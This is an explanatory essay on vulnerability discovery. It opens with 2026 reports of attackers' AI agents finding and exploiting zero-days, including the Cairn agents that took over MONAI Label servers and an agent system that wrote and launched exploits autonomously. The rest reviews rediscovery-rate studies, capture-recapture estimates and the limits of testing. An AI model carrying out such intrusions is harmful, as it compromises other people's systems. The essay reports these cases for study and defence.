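In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several well-known criminal groups were working together on a plan to attack a large number of systems. Google's analysts found that one of the exploits for the campaign used a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began.

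The analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Their published evidence is mainly the style of the code, which had long teaching-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked for help with the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that the flaw was a type of logic error that language models are good at noticing and older automated tools tend to miss. If the criminals never used the exploit, the flaw does not meet Google's definition of a zero-day, which requires real attacks.

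The evidence is more direct in a case that Amazon published in November. On 10 September, Amazon's investigators found a server running Cairn, an open-source system that directs AI agents to test network security. The operator had left the server open to the internet without a password, so the investigators could read the instructions and the agents' record of their work. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the operator gave the agents the addresses of machines at universities in East Asia and told them to gain control of the machines, but did not choose each step.

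*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes AI agents that made unsuccessful attempts on one server for about 16 hours and guessed passwords without success for more than six hours. The agents then turned to MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to label medical scans and train imaging models. They went from examining it to exploiting a previously unknown flaw in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the flaw to take full control of the server.

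Amazon judged with high confidence that this was a zero-day because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw. Someone may have found it privately before, but the agents' logs show how they found it, which investigators can rarely establish when the attackers are human. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence but did not connect the attack to a known group or a government. Amazon also believed that the operator had used the flaw against a second university but had not confirmed this.

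MONAI Label's maintainers fixed the flaw in the source code on 19 October, after Amazon contacted them. By 21 November they had not released a version with the fix, and the newest release dated from 2024. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10. By 24 November, CISA had added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws and US agencies had instructions to patch it, according to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026).

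*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a second exposed server that Google discovered in November. It held a system of AI agents that studied newly released patches for web applications, then wrote and launched exploits with no human involved. The system sped up attacks on flaws that others had found and vendors had fixed, rather than zero-days. In May, Google had also seen a North Korean group send thousands of prompts to an AI model to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them.

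Both servers were discovered because their operators failed to secure them. Google's analysts also note that current attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though the analysts expect this to change. More careful users of the same tools may already have found zero-days that defenders have not noticed. Even known cases take time to become public. On 30 September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a zero-day against AI infrastructure. The attack on MONAI Label, which arguably counts as one, had happened earlier that month, but Amazon did not publish its account until November.

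## How many vulnerabilities remain, and how often two people find the same one

Fixing a flaw protects users from attackers who would otherwise have found that same flaw, so the value of a fix depends on how many other flaws the product contains. Suppose an attacker secretly knows of one flaw, and the vendor finds and fixes ten at random. The chance that the attacker's flaw is among those ten is 50% if the product had 20 flaws, but only 0.05% if it had 20,000.

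Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but the rediscovery rate gives some indication of how many remain. This is the share of known flaws that a second person or group finds independently. Two people are more likely to find the same flaws when there are few to find. The rate matters to anyone deciding whether searching is worthwhile, and to governments deciding whether to report the flaws they know of or keep them for spying.

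### Rescorla's case against searching

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* makes the best-known argument that finding flaws may not be worth the effort. He presented it at a workshop in 2004 and published it in a journal in 2005. He imagines a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw and must choose between reporting it and keeping quiet.

If the researcher reports the flaw, the vendor publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not updated. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks. But an attacker may find the flaw independently and exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a fix anyway, which adds C_pub. If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces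 the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to be above 50% if secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, and above 80% if they do a quarter as much. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less harm, because only a few attackers know of the flaw and heavy use of it would alert defenders.

Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people found flaws. If searching uses up the supply of flaws, people should find fewer in any one version of a program as that version ages. He took 1,678 flaws in widely used programs from a US government database and looked closely at four products, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a reliable decline. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the usable records, which he knew would exaggerate any decline,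 people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

If there is no decline, the supply of flaws is effectively endless, p is close to zero, and reporting them does more harm than good. Rescorla argued that a slow decline hardly changes the result, because harm that comes years later counts for less than harm today. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, discounting future harm by 3% a year would reduce the expected harm to 89% of what it would be if it happened now. Reporting would then be worthwhile only if discovery by attackers did at least 12% more harm than an ordinary announcement. At a discount rate of 12%, it would have to do about 50% more harm.

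Rescorla thought even 10% more harm was unlikely, partly because of an estimate that vulnerabilities attackers keep secret leak after about a month. Bilge and Dumitraș later found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, which suggests he was too optimistic. But they also found that attacks surged after disclosure, which supports his view that publication causes most of the harm.

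He limited the argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, not research into new kinds, and said it changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. It also weakens if users update quickly, since C_pub is the cost of attacks on people who have not yet updated. Many phones and browsers now update themselves, so the argument applies less to them than to equipment that administrators have to update by hand.

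### The replies

Most of the replies dispute the value of p. Atefi and colleagues quote a conjecture by the security writer Bruce Schneier that when one person finds a flaw, someone else has probably found it recently or will soon. They also cite a call by the security specialist Dan Geer for long-term studies of rediscovery. If Schneier is right, a researcher who keeps a flaw secret usually leaves users exposed to someone else who knows about it.

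Thor Lancelot Simon made a similar objection on a mailing list in June 2004, writing that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied in the same thread that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. He also argued, in a passage Simon (2004) quotes in *Re: Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that if two people who check the same code find the same bugs, it is hard to explain why obvious errors survive for years in popular programs. Heartbleed fits both positions, since two parties found it within two weeks of each other after everyone had missed it for two years.

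In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, a 2005 reply to Rescorla, Ozment examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 named a finder. Some flaws had several named finders, so Ozment read their announcements and wrote to them to learn whether they had worked together. In 14 cases (7.7%), at least two finders had discovered the flaw independently.

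Ozment's figure of 7.7% shows that p is not zero, but not that reporting does more good than harm. If p is 7.7%, secret attacks would have to do 12 times as much harm as public ones to satisfy Rescorla's formula. But Ozment's figure is a minimum, because it includes only people who reported a flaw while Microsoft was still preparing the fix and whom Microsoft chose to credit. In the formula, p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw at any time while people use the product.

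### Whether searching uses up the supply

Ozment also doubted Rescorla's evidence that the supply of vulnerabilities barely declines, because the database Rescorla used often had the wrong dates for when a flaw entered the code and when somebody found it. He turned to OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They keep a public history of every change, so he could trace each flaw back to the day somebody wrote the faulty code.

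People found 39 flaws in version 2.2 over 30 months. Ozment fitted several statistical models to these finds, and two matched the data acceptably. One estimated that about 4 flaws remained, with an upper limit of 18 on its 95% range. The other estimated about 11.

These forecasts turned out to be far too low. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, followed version 2.3, which shared most of its code with 2.2, for seven and a half years. They found 87 flaws that had been present from the start. According to their table of repairs, developers fixed 27 of these in roughly the first two years, the period Ozment had already studied, and 60 afterwards. Ozment added a note to his earlier paper telling readers to use the new analysis, since the decline starts later and is slower than he had predicted.

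Reports of the original flaws still fell, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The one model that fitted the new data estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. Half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. New code added another 53 known flaws, so the total in the current version could stay level even as the old code improved.

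In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD records to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox records. They conclude that both products have become less vulnerable over time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

This evidence doesn't settle the dispute for software in general. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers worked hard on security, and a product with less careful developers may not improve in the same way. Nobody recorded how many people were searching for vulnerabilities, so part of the decline could be due to fewer people looking. After Heartbleed, by contrast, more people worked on OpenSSL, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

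### Measured rates of rediscovery

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained data on flaws that their finders wanted to keep secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of which were still not publicly known. Ablon's conference slides of the same title put the number at 207 and describe the source of the data, code-named BUSBY, as a private research group that serves as a proxy for a nation-state.

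To calculate a rediscovery rate, the RAND researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they counted what share of the group's stock other people had found and made public. They removed those flaws, carried the rest forward and added the group's new finds. The published rate, which is the median share over all the intervals, was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the whole 14 years, 40% of the flaws became public.

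The widely quoted figure of 5.7% probably understates a flaw's chance of becoming public within a year. The group's stock at the end of a year includes flaws it found only weeks before, which other people have had little time to find. A curve fitted to the same data, on the assumption that the chance of becoming public is constant, gave an average life of 6.9 years. That implies a chance of about 13.5% a year, more than twice the published rate. RAND also estimated that a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, which again suggests a higher figure.

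Flashpoint, a security company, raises another doubt about the RAND data: RAND probably knew when the second finder reported a flaw, but not when that person found it or wrote an exploit. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, puts the average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. This is one seller's impression, but the figure may be lower because Exodus sells exploits for products that more people examine.

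In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL from public bug trackers and records from Google. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it, one of which could be the vendor's own staff or testing tools. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%.

Their first version gave higher figures, which CyberScoop reported as 15% to 20% a year. After reviewers commented, the researchers checked the Chrome records by hand and found that they had relied too much on the label "duplicate". Google's automated tool ClusterFuzz had sometimes filed the same flaw twice, and some people had reported one flaw several times. Removing these cases lowered the Chrome rate by about three percentage points, to 10.8%. Similar checks lowered the Firefox rate from 17.1% to 14%.

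The Android rate, the highest of the four, is harder to verify because the researchers did not see Google's internal tracker themselves. A Google employee combined the company's public and internal records and gave them the results. Several of the duplicates also involved Stagefright, a part of Android that handles media files. Many people searched its code after researchers showed in 2015 that a single message could take over a phone.

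The last column of the table applies Rescorla's formula to each rate. It gives the ratio of harm from secret attacks to harm from public ones above which reporting a flaw is worthwhile.

| Set of flaws | Number | Time allowed for a second find | Rediscovered | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, Microsoft | 182 | Until the fix | 7.7% | 12 |
| Ablon, secret exploits | 207 | 90 days | 0.87% | 114 |
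| Same | 207 | 1 year | 5.7% | 17 |
| Same | 207 | Up to 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 | Until the fix | 10.8% | 8 |
| Same, Firefox | 472 | Until the fix | 14.0% | 6 |
| Same, Android | 352 | Until the fix | 21.9% | 4 |
| Same, OpenSSL | 57 | Until the fix | 3.5% | 28 |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread in estimates of rediscovery comes from how long each study gave a second person to find the flaw. In RAND's data, extending that period from 90 days to 14 years raises the rate from under 1% to 40% for the same exploits and finders. People have little reason to report a flaw after the vendor has fixed it, so studies of bug trackers stop counting at that point. A vendor that fixes flaws quickly will therefore appear to have less rediscovery. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project may take as little as seven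 days to fix a flaw.

The long period is more relevant to Rescorla's question because a flaw that nobody reports may stay in a product for as long as people use it. The 40% is the closest measurement of how often such flaws are found again. It would be higher if every flaw had been tracked for 14 years, but the group found some of them late in the study. However, RAND counted only flaws that became public, whoever found them, while Rescorla's p is the chance that an attacker finds one.

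Gaps in the records also lower the rates. OpenSSL's records credit only Neel Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the 3.5% leaves out the best-known rediscovery. In March 2012, two outsiders reported the same Chrome flaw a week apart, and a Google employee then commented that the company had also found it internally. Without the second outsider's report, the method would have missed the rediscovery.

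The most serious flaws seem to be rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered 16.9% of its most serious flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades. Less serious flaws may be easier to find. A rate for serious flaws alone, such as the 12.7%, may therefore be too low for flaws in general.

People who search for different purposes may find different flaws, so low overlap between bounty hunters and a group like BUSBY would not show that two spy agencies rarely hold the same flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, which measures how often secret flaws become public, not how often an adversary secretly knows of them. Ablon agrees that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

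One leak gives limited evidence of that overlap. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already exploited one of the five serious flaws in the leak, and the vendor had patched it. That is a rate of 20%, but from only five flaws, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical they were of the flaws it held.

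The timing of rediscovery suggests that a single rate may combine two kinds of flaw. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in a year came within a month of the first report. This is partly because rediscoveries are no longer counted once a flaw is fixed. But Atefi and colleagues still found an early peak after allowing for fixes, with rates for the browsers (4% to 12%) similar to the others here. Rescorla suggested that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while the large number of remaining flaws hardly shrinks. If so, Schneier is right about the obvious flaws and Rescorla may be right about the rest.

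### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a later catch carry marks. The method is called capture–recapture, and it also works for two groups searching the same software. Suppose the vendor finds 60 flaws, outsiders find 50, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the vendor's 60, or one in six. If they also found one in six of all the flaws in the product, their 50 are a sixth of the total:

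60 × 50 / 10 = 300

Together, the two groups have found 100 different flaws, counting the 10 shared ones only once, so an estimated 200 remain.

This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some are easy for everyone, so both groups will find them. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose that the product had 10 easy flaws, and that the vendor found all 10 and the outsiders found 8. Those 8 would then be among the 10 flaws that both groups found.

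| | Vendor found | Outsiders found | Both found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Hard flaws | 50 | 42 | 2 | 1,050 |
| All flaws, treated alike | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 |

Estimating the two kinds separately gives a total of 1,060 flaws, of which 960 remain. The simple calculation missed more than two-thirds of the flaws, even though all its inputs were correct. An analyst with real data would not know which flaws were easy to find, and so could not correct the estimate as precisely.

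The estimate can also be too high. If the vendor's staff examine one half of the code and outsiders examine the other, the two groups will find no flaws in common, and the formula will give an infinite total. Outsiders and staff do tend to find somewhat different flaws. Fixes also raise the estimate, because outsiders cannot find a flaw that the vendor has already removed.

In the capture–recapture example, the share of the vendor's finds that outsiders also made is an estimate of the share of all flaws that outsiders have found. By the same reasoning, RAND's 40% rediscovery rate would mean that everyone else had found roughly 40% of the flaws that a skilled private group could find and exploit. The true share could be lower if the flaws that became public were mostly the easy ones.

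Another method, known as Good–Turing estimation, answers a different question, which is how likely the next find is to be a new flaw:

chance that the next find is new ≈ number of flaws seen exactly once / total number of finds

Suppose researchers send in 100 valid reports. They report 55 flaws once each, 15 flaws twice and 5 flaws three times, which makes 75 different flaws. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 55%. To see why, imagine that one of the 100 reports, picked at random, had arrived last. There is a 55% chance that it is the only report of its flaw, in which case the flaw would have been new when the report arrived.

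The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to software and checks for failures. Most failures are new at first, but nearly all are repeats after a long run. The tester can then use the estimate to judge how few new failures another hour of fuzzing is likely to produce.

In Herr and colleagues' data on Chrome, 1,603 of the 1,798 serious flaws were each reported by only one party. The other 195 had at least one duplicate report, and about a fifth of those had more than one, so there were at least about 2,030 reports in all. Dividing 1,603 by 2,030 gives a rough estimate that up to 79% of further reports would describe a new flaw. Each fix prevented some duplicates, so the real figure would be lower if flaws stayed open to rediscovery.

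Many flaws can remain even when the chance of finding a new one is low. A 2% chance could come from one unknown flaw that turns up in 2% of finds, or from 20,000 unknown flaws that each turn up in one find in a million. The estimate applies only to searches done in the same way. A fuzzer may have almost stopped finding new flaws in a program while a person who reads the code, or an attacker who uses another technique, finds one on the first day.

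### Searchers who use the same AI models

The first reason Ozment gave for rediscovery was that people use similar tools. Fashion can also lead people to the same flaws. When file handling in graphics libraries became a popular target in 2004, researchers published 22 flaws there in three months. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even if both finders had used the same fuzzer, because attackers can run a widely available fuzzer too. The same reasoning applies to AI models that vendors, outside researchers and attackers can all rent or download.

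Few measurements of this exist. In 2026, OpenAI's tool Codex Security independently found faulty code matching four of the six vulnerabilities that developers then fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a program that helps home routers and other devices manage network connections. That rate, 67%, is much higher than any in the earlier studies, but six flaws in one program are too few to generalise from. The exploit attempt against PHP that Amazon recorded four days before disclosure in October could be another rediscovery, though a leak would explain it equally well.

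If shared models make rediscovery more common, p in Rescorla's formula rises and keeping quiet about a flaw becomes more dangerous. A vendor that runs the same model as an attacker is also more likely to fix a flaw the attacker has found. But the higher overlap would make capture–recapture less reliable. If Codex Security had found 20 flaws in dnsmasq altogether, capture–recapture would put the total at 20 × 6 / 4 = 30. That estimate would be too low if the other finders had used similar models, because flaws those models tend to miss would be absent from both lists.

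## Whether discovery after release is unavoidable in complex software

Estimates of how many flaws remain in released software bear on a common argument, that no vendor could have found them all first. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any complex system still contains flaws when its vendor releases it.
2. Testing before release covers only part of what the system can do.
3. After release, many outsiders search the system, with different methods and strong motives.
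4. Outsiders will therefore find some serious flaws first.

The premises do not support the stronger claim, which people often make, that only adversaries will find some of the flaws. Even when an attacker found a flaw first, an outside researcher might soon have reported it for a bounty.

### Systems released with flaws

The first premise is safe to accept for ordinary large software. Vander Stoep (2025) estimates in *Rust in Android* that Android's code in C and C++, the traditional languages for operating systems, has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities (memory errors like Heartbleed) per million lines.

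Some software comes with a mathematical proof that it is correct. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that the code does what its specification requires, and a computer checked every step. The proof covers all possible inputs, so it rules out whole kinds of flaws, including memory errors. While working on it, the team found more than a hundred defects that its earlier testing had missed.

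The proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate per line, a proof for an operating system of 35 million lines would take about 80,000 person-years, although later projects could reuse some of the tools.

A proof also covers only the part of the system it describes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. Each had a computer-checked proof, yet the study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

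Some of these bugs were serious. Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces, because the connecting code was written as if a single network read would return the whole request. A specially written request could also inject extra commands into the server. Two faults in IronFleet's tools could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The faulty connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, and the researchers built a testing kit for them that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Although the systems still had flaws, the proofs confined the known ones to a small area where testers could concentrate.

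Changing the programming language is a much easier way to remove one kind of flaw. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine code, rejects most code that could misuse memory and adds checks that stop the program if it is about to do so. Android's developers began moving new work to such languages around 2019 and left most of the old code unchanged. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the earlier drop in share was not merely due to other flaws becoming more common.

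The old code improved without a rewrite because people kept finding and fixing its flaws. In Google's simulation of this process, a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average. If its chance of discovery is the same each year, the fraction of flaws left after t years is

e^(−t/2.5)

After five years, 13.5% of the flaws remain, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes in a 2022 study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4. Much of this decline comes from finding flaws after release, since the old code was already on people's phones. The new language only prevents further memory errors.

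Android now has about 5 million lines of Rust, and its team has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with 1,000 for C and C++. One case is too few for a precise rate, and people have had many more years to search the C and C++ code. But even if the Rust code had five more such flaws, the rate for C and C++ would still be more than 800 times higher.

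The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, in the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code where programmers may bypass some of the compiler's rules. The flaw never reached a public release. Another of Android's protections had turned the error into a visible crash, which helped the team identify it. However, memory-safe languages don't prevent missing permission checks or badly designed logins, and more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities are now something other than memory errors.

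### What tests can show

In 1969 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. A test shows only what a program does with one input under one set of conditions. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all. With two 64-bit numbers, it would need about 10²² years.

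Testers therefore have to choose inputs based on what they think might go wrong. A single test with a false message length could have exposed Heartbleed, but a tester would have had to think of trying it.

One objection is that testers do not need to try every input, because a tool can analyse the code without running it. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as proof that such tools must fail. The theorem concerns any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack, such as never revealing a password. No single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. Any automatic flaw detector will therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

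Despite the theorem, a particular program can still be free of flaws, and people may be able to prove it. The seL4 team needed a proof for only one program, and people guided the computer through it. Rust's compiler avoids the difficulty by rejecting some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states. Somebody could in principle check them all, but for a large program this would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

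### Diminishing returns from testing

Vendors can always test more, but each extra hour tends to achieve less. If a single bug shows up in a fraction E of random tests, its chance of going undetected through t tests is about e^(−Et). A bug that shows up in one test out of 100 has a 37% chance of going undetected through 100 tests, but less than a 0.005% chance through 1,000.

A large system has many bugs, and some show up far more often than others. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain why the reliability of such a system improves much more slowly than the formula for one bug suggests. Under fairly general assumptions, its failure rate after t tests is

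failure rate ≈ k / t

where k is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code and on how much of the system the tests cover. Ten times as much testing therefore reduces the failure rate only by a factor of ten.

After 1,000 hours of testing, testers have removed the bugs that show up every few hours, and those that show up once in a million hours still cause few failures. Most failures come from bugs that show up about once in 1,000 hours. When testers remove those, rarer bugs cause most of the remaining failures. A vendor that wants a product to run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore has to test it for at least about 10,000 hours. An earlier study of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems found the same pattern.

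Brady and colleagues also derive the number of bugs left after t tests, where N₀ is the number at the start:

N ≈ N₀ − k log t

Each doubling of testing removes roughly the same number of bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found this pattern when they ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. In a set of 25 programs that each had a known vulnerability, the number of vulnerabilities found in a fixed time rose by roughly the same amount whenever the number of machines doubled. A vendor therefore needs exponentially more machines to find linearly more flaws in the same time.

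Finding the same flaws faster takes much less additional computing power than finding new ones. Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines could find in under a minute what one machine had taken nearly six hours to find. They rescaled their recorded times rather than running 512 machines, and assumed that the machines would share their progress instantly. A real search would need more time or more machines.

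These results explain why vendors cannot test until no flaws are left, but attackers face the same difficulty. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers for a month on 2.5 million machines, a hundred times its usual number, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzers would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. An attacker who uses the same tool after the vendor has to start where the vendor stopped, when each new flaw takes much more computing power to find.

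An attacker can avoid the need for so much extra computing power by using a better tool. Cornelius Aschermann, a security specialist who commented on the results, pointed out that the difficulty of finding a given bug depends on the tool. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of a program's input can explore more of the code with a fraction of the computing power. Böhme and Falk's rule covers only fuzzers that choose their inputs at random. It also depends on a program having a few flaws that are very easy to find and many that are very hard. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, adding machines would help much more.

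### Anderson's attacker and defender

The best-known calculation in favour of the attacker assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a member of the Irish Republican Army who wants to break into a British Army computer. The attacker has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The army's defender has the source code, dozens of staff with doctorates and help from allied governments, which together provide 10 million hours of testing a year. The software has a million bugs, and each appears on average once in a billion hours of testing.

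Together, the million bugs show up once every 1,000 hours, so the attacker expects to find one in a year. Each bug shows up once in a billion hours, so in 10 million hours the defender finds about 1% of them, or 10,000. The chance that the attacker's bug is among those is therefore about 1%. At that rate, the defender would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding it.

Anderson's paper gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the assumptions he states lead to 10,000 bugs and 1%. The corrected figures strengthen his argument because they make the defender's position worse.

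Anderson considers the objection that perhaps only 1% of bugs affect security. The attacker's work would then be 100 times harder, but the defender would be no more likely to find the same flaw, because that depends only on how hard each flaw is to find and how long the defender searches.

| Security flaws in the system | Hours for the attacker to expect one | Flaws the defender finds in 10 million hours | Chance that the defender has found the attacker's flaw |
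|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | About 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 million | About 1 | 1% |

In the last row, the attacker needs as many hours as the defender has. On these assumptions, a vendor gains far more by writing software with fewer flaws than by hunting for flaws one at a time. Anderson suggests two ways to do this. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of flaws, as Rust later did for memory errors in Android's new code. The part of the system that security depends on might also be made small enough for people to find all its bugs, which is the approach behind seL4.

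The result is very different if some flaws are harder to find than others, as in the model Anderson developed with Brady and Ball. After the defender's 10 million hours of testing, the failure rate is k divided by 10 million, where k is a constant, so an attacker who then tests in the same way for 1,000 hours expects to find k/10,000 flaws. Suppose that each tenfold increase in testing turned up 100 more flaws, which makes k about 43. The attacker then expects to find 0.004 flaws, or has about one chance in 230 of finding any, because the defender has already removed most of the flaws that are easy enough to find in 1,000 hours.

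Real products seem to have both easy and hard flaws, since measured rediscovery rates are mostly well above the 1% in Anderson's example. A small attacker who only repeats the vendor's tests will probably fail. The argument that outsiders will find some flaws first therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that they search differently.

### Different and hostile searchers

Brady and colleagues describe how, after a team has tested a program until it finds few new bugs, the next tester often quickly finds several important ones. The first team's tests cover only some uses of the program, so bugs that appear only in other uses remain as common as before. The team's measured failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how the program will behave for customers. Brady and colleagues recommend that vendors have several testers work at the same time, using different approaches.

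Motive also affects how well people find flaws. Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a system after its release, such as competitors and research students who want recognition. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, so students in Germany could no longer watch it legally. These students, whom no vendor would have thought to recruit, put a great deal of effort into breaking the encryption.

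A vendor could hire outsiders to attack its product before release, as Intel did for TDX. This should help with attacks that somebody already knows how to look for. It is less likely to help with a new kind of attack, because the vendor and the people it hires may not think of it in the few months available.

Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018, are the standard example. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, and a program can detect them by timing its own reads. In Meltdown, a program used this method to read memory reserved for the operating system. In Spectre, an attacker made another program leak its data through the same kind of trace.

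Intel had sold processors with the Meltdown flaw since the 1990s. Chip designers mainly test whether programs get the right results, and programs on these processors did. Meltdown leaked data through timing, which the processor's specification did not cover. Even the formally verified seL4 kernel needed a change to protect it from Meltdown on affected Intel processors. Its code still met its specification, but its proof assumed that the hardware kept the system's memory private.

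Chipmakers might have been able to find flaws like Spectre and Meltdown before outside researchers did. Researchers had known since the 1990s that timing can reveal secrets, and a chipmaker could have paid people to look for ways to exploit early execution. Meltdown went undiscovered for more than 20 years, and then several groups found it independently within months of each other in 2017. This suggests that it became much easier to find once researchers had developed methods for studying the cache. A team at Intel using the same methods might have found it in 2017, but by then the affected processors had been in use for years.

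After somebody publishes a new kind of attack, others usually follow. Anderson describes the specialised processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, which had been around for about 20 years but received little attention outside the payment industry. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, which left the technology largely ineffective. An estimate of the remaining flaws made in 1999 would have missed all of these because, as Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* notes, some bugs may belong to classes that nobody yet knows.

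### New code and the time attackers need to learn it

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws disclosed from 1999 to early 2008 in 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. In 431 of the releases (62%), people took longer to find the first flaw than to get from the first to the second. If outsiders began with the easy flaws, they would be expected to find flaws fastest just after a release. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. Clark and colleagues call this period the honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new release.

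The effect is modest. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in about half of all releases, and the yearly figures range from 49% to 71%. New releases may also have few users at first, which gives attackers less reason to study them. Clark and colleagues list other possible reasons why the second flaw is found faster. The first flaw may lead people to similar ones, the tools made to find it may work again, or news of it may attract more attackers.

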